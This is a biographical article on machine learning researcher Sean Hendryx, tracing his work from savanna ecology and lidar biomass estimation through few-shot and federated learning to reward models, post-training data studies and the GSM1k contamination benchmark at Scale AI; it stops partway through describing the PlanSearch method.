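# Sean Hendryx: professional biography of a machine learning researcher

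## Who is Sean Hendryx, and what did he do before Scale AI?

Sean M. Hendryx is a machine learning researcher who led research teams at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. He came to machine learning from ecology, and reached Scale by way of two computer vision start-ups. In outline:

- To 2017 or later: University of Arizona, with a master's thesis in natural resources in 2017 and a second master's degree focused on machine learning.
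- Until January 2019: engineer at Explorer AI (also written Explorer.ai), which made maps for self-driving cars.
- January 2019 to May 2022: Standard Cognition, which built shops without cashiers.
- From May 2022: Scale AI, where he worked first on data quality and later led research on reasoning and agents. He has since left.

The months come from The Org's *Sean Hendryx*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts. The first month is consistent with news reports from January 2019, when Standard Cognition bought Explorer AI. The descriptions of his work in each job come mostly from Hendryx himself, on an undated web page. He is not Dan Hendrycks, the similarly named director of the Center for AI Safety.

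Scale AI supplies training data for other companies' models. It combines people who write or label data with software that checks their work, and calls such a system a "data engine". In July 2025 it reported rising demand for PhD-level problems in mathematics, coding and the sciences. The company is valued at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), based on a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake; its customers include Meta, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense. The founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in 2025. A year later the company shifted towards selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive, Francis deSouza, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the big AI labs, according to Faisal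 (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training is later training meant to make it useful and well behaved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps; Scale AI's *Advancing safe and reliable AI* gives software engineering and using a web browser as examples. On a machine learning paper, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, so the position of Hendryx's name roughly indicates his role in each paper.

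### Arizona: thirsty trees and laser scans

Hendryx says he earned two master's degrees at Arizona, one focused on machine learning and the other on remote sensing (measuring land from a distance, for example with lasers or aerial cameras). His advisers were Clayton Morrison in the School of Information, where Hendryx was a researcher in the ML4AI lab, and Greg Barron-Gafford, who studied dryland ecosystems. The Org lists only one combined degree. An archive entry for his thesis confirms the remote sensing degree, which was in natural resources. The evidence for the machine learning degree is his own account, though papers from 2019 and 2021 list the School of Information as his affiliation.

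Hendryx's first publications were in plant ecology. In a semi-arid savanna, grass grows under mesquite trees even though both need the same scarce water, and ecologists have long wanted to know why. One proposed explanation is hydraulic redistribution, in which water moves through roots from wet soil to dry soil. If a taproot lifts deep water and releases it into the topsoil, the grass could use it.

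Barron-Gafford, Sanchez-Cañete and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts of hydraulic redistribution on grass–tree competition vs facilitation*, tested this by measuring sap flow in taproots and lateral roots, along with photosynthesis and carbon dioxide exchange. The idea failed because roots mostly carried water down rather than up, and the trees used nearly all the water that the taproot did lift. Trees and grass competed on every timescale, from a single rainfall to a whole growing season. The team concluded that the benefit grass gets from trees is relief from light and heat.

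A year later, *Impact of Hydraulic Redistribution on Multispecies Vegetation Water Use* (Lee, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) quantified the process by combining field data with a computer model of the canopy. In the simulation of 2015, roots moved 13% of wet-season rain to soil deeper than 1.5 metres, and 9% of that water returned to the top half metre in the dry season. Redistributed water supported 47% of the mesquite's transpiration (the water a plant loses through its leaves) but only 9% of the understory's, assuming that it mixes fully with the other water in the soil. Both papers found that the tree has the advantage over the understory, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2018 paper's eight authors had all worked on the 2017 one. Hendryx contributed to both papers but led neither; he was listed fourth of 13 authors on the first and fourth of eight on the second.

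Hendryx's thesis, *Quantifying biomass from point clouds by connecting representations of ecosystem structure* (2017), is about estimating the mass of plants over a large area without cutting them down and weighing them, which matters for tracking how much carbon the land holds. The estimates are based on point clouds, which are large sets of positions in space, each marking a spot on a surface. Lidar produces a point cloud by timing reflected laser pulses, and structure from motion produces one by comparing overlapping photographs.

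A point cloud doesn't show which points belong to which plant or how much each plant weighs. Researchers usually divide the cloud into single trees or clumps of trees, measure something simple about each, such as its height, and fit a regression from that measurement to biomass. Neuenschwander, Krofcheck and Litvak (2014) describe this method in *Lidar point cloud representation of canopy structure for biomass estimation*. In shrubland, dividing the cloud is error-prone because the crowns run into one another. Another approach predicts the biomass of whole square plots instead of individual plants. But such a model often works only at the grid size used to fit it, and it needs many field measurements, which are slow and expensive to collect.

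Hendryx's answer was an algorithm called APTEC, for Assign Points To Existing Clusters. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Software segments the point cloud into clusters, each one a guess at a plant canopy.
2. Field workers measure real plants on the ground.
3. APTEC matches the field data to the clusters, taking the clusters as they are.
4. The matched pairs become training data for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), which learns to predict biomass from the features of a cluster.

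The matches also show how good the segmentation was. Because the model works on clusters instead of grid squares, it doesn't depend on a particular grid size.

He tried it on a shrubland in southern Arizona, testing each measurement with a model that had not seen it (leave-one-out cross-validation). On terrestrial lidar (scans from the ground), the random forest cut the mean absolute error by 41% compared with a standard formula that converts the size of a mesquite into biomass, and by 36.2% compared with a second formula he had inferred for the whole ecosystem. If both percentages refer to the same test data, the second formula was only about 8% better than the first, so nearly all of the improvement came from the learned model rather than a better formula. Across all data sources, the best model reduced error by 22.5%. The advantage was largest where the clustering was poor, which makes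 sense because a random forest can learn what a badly drawn clump tends to weigh, while a formula for one mesquite treats the clump as a single large plant.

This was a single site, and the shortage of field data that motivated the thesis continues. Stone (2025), in *Toward Interpretable, Data-Driven Frameworks for 3D Point-Cloud Analysis in Forest Ecology*, lists scarce annotated data as one of the three main obstacles to deep learning on ecological point clouds. Some researchers now train models instead on simulated forest plots, where they know the exact wood volume.

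### From maps for cars to shops without cashiers

After Arizona, Hendryx joined Explorer AI as what he calls its first engineer. Akshay Goel, Tushar Dadlani and Nagasrikanth Kallakuri had founded the company on mapping technology from Carnegie Mellon University. Standard Cognition announced on 7 January 2019 that it had bought the start-up, and a team of seven moved over, according to TMCnet's *Standard Cognition Acquires Robotic Mapping Startup Explorer.ai* (2019). In a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Cashierless checkout startup Standard Cognition acquires Explorer.ai for in-store maps*, the founders said they sold because self-driving cars were arriving too slowly and they needed either much more money or a partner.

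Standard Cognition wanted the maps for its checkout system for shops, which used ceiling cameras to work out what was on the shelves, where each customer stood and which items they had taken, so that people could leave without queuing to pay. Standard planned to sell the technology to existing retailers, while Amazon was building its own Go stores on the same principle. Every new shop had to be mapped first, and Explorer's software cut that job from hours to minutes, according to Standard AI's own announcement, *Standard has acquired robotic mapping startup!* (2019).

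Hendryx stayed for more than three years and rose to senior staff engineer and technical lead for deep learning. He worked on video action recognition, which identifies what a person in a video is doing, such as taking a packet in a shop or putting it back. He also led the move of the company's human pose estimation software, which locates a person's joints in an image, from the TensorFlow 1 programming framework to PyTorch. He built the service that ran the models on live video. All of this is his own description, and Standard Cognition published little that would confirm or contradict it.

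The only outside record of the work is Predictive Analytics World's *Full Machine Learning Week 8-Track Agenda 2020* (2020), which lists Hendryx as a keynote speaker at Deep Learning World in Las Vegas on 2 June 2020. The agenda, which already included sessions on COVID-19, shows only that the talk was planned. The talk's topic was products that depend on many neural networks feeding one another instead of on one. Splitting up the problem means that each network needs fewer examples, separate teams can work on separate parts, and engineers can test the output of each stage, but it also adds complexity. For example, if a pose model feeds an action model, retraining the pose model changes the action model's input. The training data for both models also keeps changing. Hendryx proposed that developers record and share the exact state of data and models so that any of them could reproduce a result.

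The company has since renamed itself Standard AI and analyses how shoppers move around a store. In January 2026 it bought Pathr.ai, a specialist in that field, as Vimal (2026) reported in *Standard AI acquires Pathr.ai to strengthen in-store spatial analytics*.

### Learning from a handful of images

While at Standard Cognition, Hendryx kept publishing with Morrison's lab. He was first author of two papers, and Morrison was last author of both. The papers address different forms of the problem from the thesis, which was how to train a model with as few labels as possible, because labels are expensive.

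In *Meta-Learning Initializations for Image Segmentation* (2019), Hendryx, Hein and colleagues applied meta-learning to image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object. Drawing these masks by hand is slow. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Their method searches for initial network weights, $\theta$, that can be adapted to a new kind of object with a little ordinary training.

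The original method for this, MAML, requires second derivatives, which are costly to compute. The paper used two cheaper approximations, called FOMAML and Reptile. Take one task, and split its examples into a set $D^{tr}$ and a set $D^{val}$. Write $\theta^{tr}$ for the weights after a few steps of training on $D^{tr}$, $\theta^{val}$ for the weights after carrying on from there with $D^{val}$, and $\theta^{both}$ for the weights after training from $\theta$ on all the examples together. With a small step size $\beta$, the starting point then moves as follows:

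$$\text{Reptile:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\theta^{both} - \theta)$$

$$\text{FOMAML:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\theta^{val} - \theta^{tr})$$

Reptile moves the starting point towards the weights reached by training on everything. FOMAML uses only the further change in the weights from training on the second set after the first. In an invented network with one weight that starts at 0, training on the first set brings the weight to 4, continuing on the second brings it to 5, and training on everything at once also brings it to 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, Reptile moves the start to 0.5 and FOMAML moves it to 0.1. Because FOMAML corrects only for what the first set doesn't teach, it should favour starting points that generalise from one set of examples to another.

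The researchers used FSS-1000, a dataset of 1,000 kinds of object with ten labelled images each, and held back 240 of those kinds for testing. They measured intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the area they cover together. With five labelled images per kind of object, the best version scored 82.8%, against 80.1% for the method published with the dataset. With one image, the scores were 76.5% and 73.5%.

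These were the best results on the dataset at the time, but the choice between FOMAML and Reptile had little to do with them. With the same network and five images, the two tied at 79.9% and 79.8%. FOMAML as originally defined, with two sets that share no images, did worse (75.0%). The version that worked let the sets overlap, which removes some of the reason for having two. Much of the final gain came from using a larger network and from tuning how the model adapts to a new object after meta-training. The best learning rate for this adaptation was orders of magnitude smaller than the one used in meta-training, with far more steps. The same tuning raised the accuracy of a rival method, plain training on all the objects at once, from 25% to 45%, which is a reason not to read too much into the size of the gap between meta-learning and its competitors.

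Hendryx and his co-authors also built a second small dataset, FP-k, with five kinds of object and 400 training images for each, to test how the results changed with more labelled examples. The meta-learned starting point beat ordinary transfer learning (starting from a network trained on other images, then training it on the new ones) only up to 10 labelled examples. Beyond that, the two performed equally well. This is arguably the more useful result, because it means that somebody who can label a few dozen images gains nothing from the more complicated method. The exact figure of 10 is uncertain, since it comes from only five kinds of object and the researchers also changed their tuning procedure at 10 examples.

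### Sharing what many devices have learned

In *Federated Reconnaissance* (2021), Hendryx, Bradley Walls and colleagues moved from studying one learner to studying many. The US Naval Sea Systems Command paid for part of the work. Walls was at the company Areté Associates, and Hendryx did some of the work at Stanford University, where, according to The Org, he took computer science courses.

In this problem, several devices in the field ("clients") each meet new kinds of object, see a few examples of each, and report periodically to a central server. The server should learn to recognise everything any client has seen and send that ability back to all of them, without anyone transmitting all the images or retraining from scratch. Neural networks are bad at this by default because a network trained only on new classes loses the ability to recognise the old ones, which is called catastrophic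 forgetting.

The paper's solution was to avoid retraining altogether. A prototypical network, an existing method, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average of those lists over a class is the prototype of that class. To classify a new image, the network finds the nearest prototype. Learning a class just means computing an average, and merging two clients' knowledge means averaging their averages, weighted by how many images each has seen:

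$$\mu_{new} = \mu_{old} + \frac{k_{new}-k_{old}}{k_{new}}\,(\bar z - \mu_{old})$$

Here $\mu_{old}$ is the stored prototype, based on $k_{old}$ images, $\bar z$ is the incoming one, and $k_{new}$ is the total number of images.

Suppose client A has seen 10 pictures of a buoy and has the prototype (2, 4), and client B has seen 30 and has (6, 0). (Real prototypes in the paper had up to 1,600 numbers, not two.) The total is 40, so B's weight is 30/40 = 0.75. The difference between the prototypes is (4, −4), and adding three quarters of it, (3, −3), to A's prototype gives the merged prototype, (5, 1). Pooling all 40 pictures would give the same result, but here neither client has to send any. A plain average would have given (4, 2), with too much weight on A's small sample. The method requires that both clients use the same network and that no picture is counted twice.

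The main reported gains come from a simpler test with only one client. After learning 600 classes from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, a small prototypical network was over 22 percentage points more accurate than OML, an earlier method designed for learning classes in sequence. After 20 classes from mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, it led by over 33 points. The team ran its own reproduction of OML, so the size of these gaps depends on how faithful that reproduction was.

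For the problem with many clients they built a new benchmark from mini-ImageNet, with 50 classes to learn beforehand and 50 to meet in the field, spread over five clients. A selection of the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Time to run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all images from all clients | 47.1% | 4 days |
| Prototypes, keeping the numbers for every image | 37.4% | 1.5 hours |
| Prototypes, merged by running average | 36.3% | 1.5 hours |
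| iCaRL, which keeps some old images and retrains | 20.1% | 4.5 hours |
| Train on the new images only | 1.3% | 3 hours |

Guessing would score 1%, so the last row shows nearly complete catastrophic forgetting. Prototypes scored about ten points lower than full retraining but took a small fraction of the time. Merging by running average should give the same result as keeping the numbers for every image, yet it scored about a point lower. Hendryx and colleagues suspected rounding errors and left the cause for later investigation.

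Both papers date from a time when few-shot learning meant training a small network with a clever procedure. Large pretrained models now do much of that work, often from a few examples in the prompt and without any weight updates. *Federated Reconnaissance* closed with plans for larger benchmarks and for recognising objects that belong to no known class, but its four authors appear not to have published a sequel. After moving to Scale AI, Hendryx still named meta-learning among his interests, but his stated focus was getting the most out of human supervision when training much larger models.

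## What did he build and study in his first years at Scale AI?

Hendryx joined Scale AI in May 2022, and by the end of 2023 he managed both its computer vision and its generative AI machine learning teams. Sources differ on his title. The Org lists him as Machine Learning Research Engineer in its text and Head of Generative AI ML in its heading, without dating either title. Scale AI's notice for his 19 December 2023 talk, *Bringing Foundation Models to Automotive Data Engines*, lists him as Engineering Manager, Machine Learning. By 4 December 2024 he was Head of Generative AI ML, according to Scale AI's *Aligning LLMs with Representation Learning* (2024).

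The promotion probably came between the two talks. Scale AI's *Bringing Foundation Models to Automotive Data Engines* (2024), a video page posted that March, shows both job titles, but its biography of him is identical to the one from December 2024, so Scale may have updated it later. Neither he nor the company seems to have explained publicly how he came to lead the language work.

### AFM-1

Hendryx says he created AFM-1, the Automotive Foundation Model, and calls it Scale's first vision foundation model (a large model trained broadly enough to serve many tasks). Scale doesn't name the model's creator on its product pages, though it chose Hendryx to present it.

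Self-driving cars need huge numbers of labelled images. *Scale's Automotive Foundation Model*, a Scale AI sales leaflet, describes hand labelling as a bottleneck that delays products and raises costs. The model, AFM-1, makes a first attempt at the labels, called a pre-label, so that human labellers don't start from an unlabelled image.

AFM-1 can locate objects, assign a class to every pixel, or separate individual cars, all without retraining, according to Scale AI's *Meet Scale at CES 2024*. Scale AI's *Run AFM-1 in Nucleus* describes how a customer picks a dataset in Nucleus, Scale's tool for managing image collections, chooses the type of label, types the names of the classes and starts the job. A customer who later wants "vehicle" split into cars and vans can run the model again. AFM-1 needed only the name of each new kind of object, whereas Hendryx's 2019 segmentation method had needed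 at least one labelled image.

In *The Automotive Foundation Model*, Scale AI advertised labelling that was ten times faster, but gave no baseline for the figure. On the same page, the company still offers human labelling for the data customers use to evaluate their systems.

### Catching bad data

The other internal systems Hendryx describes check the quality of people's submissions. He says he led the teams that built language-model graders, custom reward models for quality control, and models to detect spam, cheating and fraud. This all comes from his own account, and he gives no accuracy figures.

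A company that pays people by the task attracts some who abuse the system. Hendryx doesn't define spam, cheating or fraud, but spam may mean submitting junk, cheating may mean pasting in a chatbot's answer when the customer is paying for a human one, and fraud may mean running several accounts. Honest work also varies in quality, and checking it takes a second expert's time. An automatic grader can check every submission and flag the doubtful ones for people to review.

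The publication list of Scale Labs, the company's research arm, includes *A Holistic Approach For Test And Evaluation Of Large Language Models* (October 2023), by Dylan Slack, Jean Wang and three others, with Hendryx last. It seems to be the work that Scale AI says combined human and AI evaluation and matched human assessment in up to 86% of cases. In August 2024 Spencer Whitehead, Jacob Phillips and Hendryx published a way to train detectors for hallucinations, which are statements about an image that the image doesn't support. To reduce the need for human annotation, they had a language model insert false phrases into captions whose phrases were already linked to parts of an image.

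### Reward models

A reward model scores another model's answers. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. (For maths, they can instead pair a correct solution with a wrong one.) The reward model $r$ reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^\ell)\big)$$

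Here $y^w$ is the preferred answer, $y^\ell$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed.

The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

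A weakness of the method is that the language model changes during training and may start to write answers unlike any that the reward model has seen. Will LeVine, then a researcher at Scale, led a study of this problem in November 2023, with Hendryx as last author. According to Scale AI, they found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and that unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. The team also proposed a way to detect such inputs. In January 2024 LeVine, Hendryx and four others published *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, on the general task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data.

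### Judging an answer before it is finished

An ordinary reward model gives one score to a complete answer, so its training contains no direct signal about which step of a long calculation went wrong. Having people label every step is expensive. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) tried to get a step-by-step signal from ordinary preference pairs.

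Vaskar Nath, a machine learning engineer who studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Toronto, became one of Hendryx's most regular collaborators. They are both authors on seven papers on the Scale Labs list. Hendryx and Whitehead shared senior authorship of this paper. It is presumably the one Hendryx calls Scale's first in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because Scale AI presented it as a main-track paper for 2024. It is harder to confirm that it was the company's first.

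A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which also reflects the text before it. The new method trains those lists directly. For every pair of answers, it draws positions at random and makes two comparisons:

- Two positions in the preferred answer, one earlier ($i$) and one later ($j$). Training makes their representations more alike.
- Any position in the preferred answer ($m$) and any position in the rejected one ($n$). Training makes their representations less alike.

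With $h$ for a representation and $\cos$ for cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction), the contrastive loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}^C = -\log\sigma\big(\cos(h^w_i, h^w_j)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(\cos(h^w_m, h^\ell_n))\big)$$

The full objective is $\mathcal{L}^R + \lambda\mathcal{L}^C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. (The paper prints $\mathcal{L}^C$ without the minus signs, but its description makes the intended direction clear.) The contrastive loss is 1.39 if all the representations are unrelated, with similarities of 0. It falls to 0.85 if the similarities are 0.8 within the good answer and −0.5 between the two answers.

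After training, the researchers averaged the representations of the last token in all the preferred training answers and called the result a goal state. The similarity between the current token and the goal state estimates whether a half-written answer will turn out well. The goal state works much like the class prototypes in *Federated Reconnaissance*, with "good answer" as the class.

They tested it mainly on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The new objective raised AUROC by about 0.05 on one and 0.09 on the other, and by an average of 0.04 on five other maths benchmarks. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5%.

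The estimate also helped choose among answers. For each problem, the researchers took a majority vote on the final answer across 50 solutions, then repeated it without the solutions whose similarity to the goal state was negative. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8k and from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH. Scale AI advertised this as filtering 55% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. That figure is for MATH (it was 25.5% on GSM8k), and it assumes that a system would stop writing each solution at its first negative similarity value.

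The new reward model helped less as a training signal. Language models trained with it did 1.7% better on average than those trained with an ordinary reward model. DPO, a simpler method that needs no separate reward model, roughly matched it on GSM8k and MATH but did worse on the other five benchmarks. Nath and colleagues suspected that the preference data limited the results, since a different model had written the solutions in it.

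They also used the goal state to steer a Llama 3 model while it wrote, and reported a 9.6% improvement in helpfulness. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because 9.6 is the difference between how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered answers (54.8%) and the baseline's (45.2%).

Maths has since become a less important use for reward models. As Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, reinforcement learning doesn't need a trained reward model when a program can check the final answer. The paper's largest gains were in maths. A learned score is still useful for choosing among answers when nobody knows the right one, and for judging qualities such as helpfulness that no simple program can check.

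### How much does post-training teach?

The second main paper of 2024 was about how many post-training examples a customer needs, which matters commercially to a company that sells them. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in the 2023 paper *LIMA*, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training mostly teaches it a style and format. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. *LIMA* reported turning a pre-trained model into a good chatbot with 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

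Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot and the judging is subjective. They took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned them on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the data ran out. The tasks were maths, coding, following instructions and questions that require combining two facts, all with standard benchmarks. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

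$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve keeps rising as examples are added, but accuracy can't pass 100%, so the law can only hold over a limited range. The fit was also less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

The most striking result came from comparing two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better.

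| Training data | Maths accuracy | Maths answers preferred | Two-fact accuracy | Two-fact answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA chat examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Task examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On maths problems, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got far fewer right. Anyone who used such preferences to measure post-training would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which data worked.

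The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, consistent with the hypothesis, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also supported this with correlations, but these are weaker evidence than the error counts, because total mistakes in maths correlated only slightly better with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$) than with formatting errors (0.93), and the analysis covered just four levels of training.

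Another experiment used 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 34% of the two-fact questions about these events, and a version trained on older two-fact questions correctly answered 71%. So the training in combining facts carried over to new facts.

The paper called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Scale AI said on its website that its team had refuted the hypothesis, which is too strong. The experiments show that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, but they don't settle whether the examples teach a new ability or make an existing one more reliable, and the paper allows for both.

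Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, discussed this point in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Citing the paper, he agreed that the hypothesis was wrong as stated and that post-training can teach new skills. But he argued that most of the gain comes from drawing out what the model learned in pre-training, and that it is hard to tell when a skill is truly new. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached conclusions closer to the Scale paper's. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes were enough to make answers safer and less toxic, but left a gap on maths and on a test of truthfulness.

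The most direct reply came from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argued that the Scale team had read the hypothesis as a claim that performance levels off quickly, and that it need not be read that way. They asked instead how short a program can be and still bring a pre-trained model to a given score, counting any prompt, training data or new weights as part of the program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8k, although no pre-trained model they tested had started above 29.6%. A program about 275 times as long brought it to only 78.4%.

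They count this as support for the hypothesis, and by their definition it is. But it doesn't contradict the Scale results, because a power law also gives large early gains and small later ones. The new definition sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, which makes the hypothesis hard to disprove.

Raghavendra and colleagues had studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, and left reinforcement learning for later. Misra and colleagues tested the combination on GSM8k with a model of one billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on eight very short examples with the right layout but wrong sums. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 69.3% of the problems within two tries, compared with 60.7% when it started from the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no examples. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%, and since correct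 sums should hardly be worse than wrong ones, differences of this size may be partly noise. The gap between a few examples and none is much larger. Across hundreds of versions, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost no help in predicting accuracy after reinforcement learning, so a curve like the one in the 2024 paper may be a poor guide to how many worked examples to buy when reinforcement learning comes next.

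## What did he work on with Summer Yue, Hugh Zhang and Zifan Wang?

Hendryx worked with these three colleagues mostly on evaluation, testing what language models can do and how safely they do it. Between May 2024 and September 2025 he co-authored five papers with one or two of them, not counting the reward-model paper, which Zhang also co-authored. His name is in the middle of the author list on all five, so the papers are better evidence of whom he worked with than of what he contributed.

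- Summer Yue was a senior author on much of Scale's evaluation research, including *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), a joint project with the Center for AI Safety. The publication list of Scale Labs marks her as a former employee by October 2025.
- Hugh Zhang worked on reasoning and how to measure it. He was first author of the arithmetic paper below and last author of the one on code planning. He had apparently left Scale by January 2025.
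- Zifan Wang studied how safety measures hold up under attack, especially in agents. In June 2025 he was first author of a paper on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The list marks him as a former employee by November 2025.

The list does not name their next employers.

SEAL was Scale's safety and evaluation lab. Hendryx doesn't mention it on his page, so his generative AI team probably worked alongside the lab rather than in it. Vaskar Nath and Jeff Da worked with both groups, co-writing the reward-model paper as well as papers with Yue and Zhang, but author lists don't show who reported to whom.

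### A fresh arithmetic test

Developers train language models on text from the web, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination, and it lets a model score well by remembering the answers. They can test for it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model should do about equally well on both sets if it has learned arithmetic, but worse on the new one if it has memorised answers.

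*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, the word problems that Hendryx's team also used to test its reward model. Yue and Michele Lunati were the senior authors, and Hendryx was 12th of 15. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new set, GSM1k, without help from a language model. Scale paid them about $180,000, including the cost of checks, or roughly $150 per problem in the final set.

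The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, so the team matched them in stages:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to invent a new one that took the same number of steps to solve.
2. A reviewer checked the problem, and another person solved it without seeing the answer. If their answers differed, the team threw the problem out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 got through this stage and 1,375 through a further audit.
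3. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models find big numbers harder.

They then used human annotators to check how closely the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team also tested two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. That check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set.

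In the final version of the paper, the largest drop was 8 percentage points. A selection of the results:

| Model | Old problems (GSM8k) | New problems (GSM1k) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% |

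The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. But even the models with large drops weren't relying only on memorization. Phi-2 solved half the new problems, none of which could have been in its training data.

The strongest models may have held up on new problems because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough that they don't need to remember answers. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. It would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. I'd add that a model that can solve 93% of new problems has at most seven percentage points to gain from memorising.

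 So the absence of a drop doesn't show that GPT-4o had never seen the old ones.

The team also looked for direct signs of memory. For each model they computed how predictable it found the text of the GSM8k test set:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. A model that has seen the text in training should give it a higher value. Models with higher values tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. That figure is reported as $r^2$ in the abstract but as the correlation itself in the analysis. If it is the correlation, the two rankings share only about 13% of their variation. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low value. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual steps, and Zhang's team suspected that correct solutions to GSM8k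 had leaked through the reward model. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

The size of a model's drop depends on the prompt. With different worked examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2. DeepSeek-Math 7B went from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 6, and its GSM8k score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, which suggests that its original score mostly reflected whether it used the right answer format. The pattern across model families held after these changes, but the ranking of any single model is uncertain.

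### Searching over plans

In September 2024 Zhang, Yue, Hendryx and others published a method for getting existing models to write better programs. A computer can check a program by running it on test cases, so if a model writes 200 programs, only one has to work. The simplest approach is repeated sampling, in which the model is given the same problem many times with some randomness. The attempts tend to be small variations on one idea, so if that idea is wrong, they all fail.

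Hendryx worked with Yue and Zhang on *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano et al., 2024), which proposes varying the idea before writing the code. The first author is Evan Wang, not Zifan Wang. Hendryx was eighth of ten authors, followed by Yue and Zhang.

Two experiments supported the approach. GPT-4o-mini solved many more problems when the prompt included a summary of a correct solution in about ten tokens of plain English. The team also had the model write 25 programs from each of 375 solution sketches it had generated. Once the sketch was fixed, the pass rate moved towards 0% or 100%, so success depended mostly on the choice of sketch.

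The method, PlanSearch, works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and lists observations about it, usually three to six.
2. The software forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. With $n$ observations there are $1+n+\binom{n}{2}$ combinations, so four observations give 11.
3. For each combination, the model reads the problem again along with those observations and derives new ones.
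4. The software combines the new observations in the same way.
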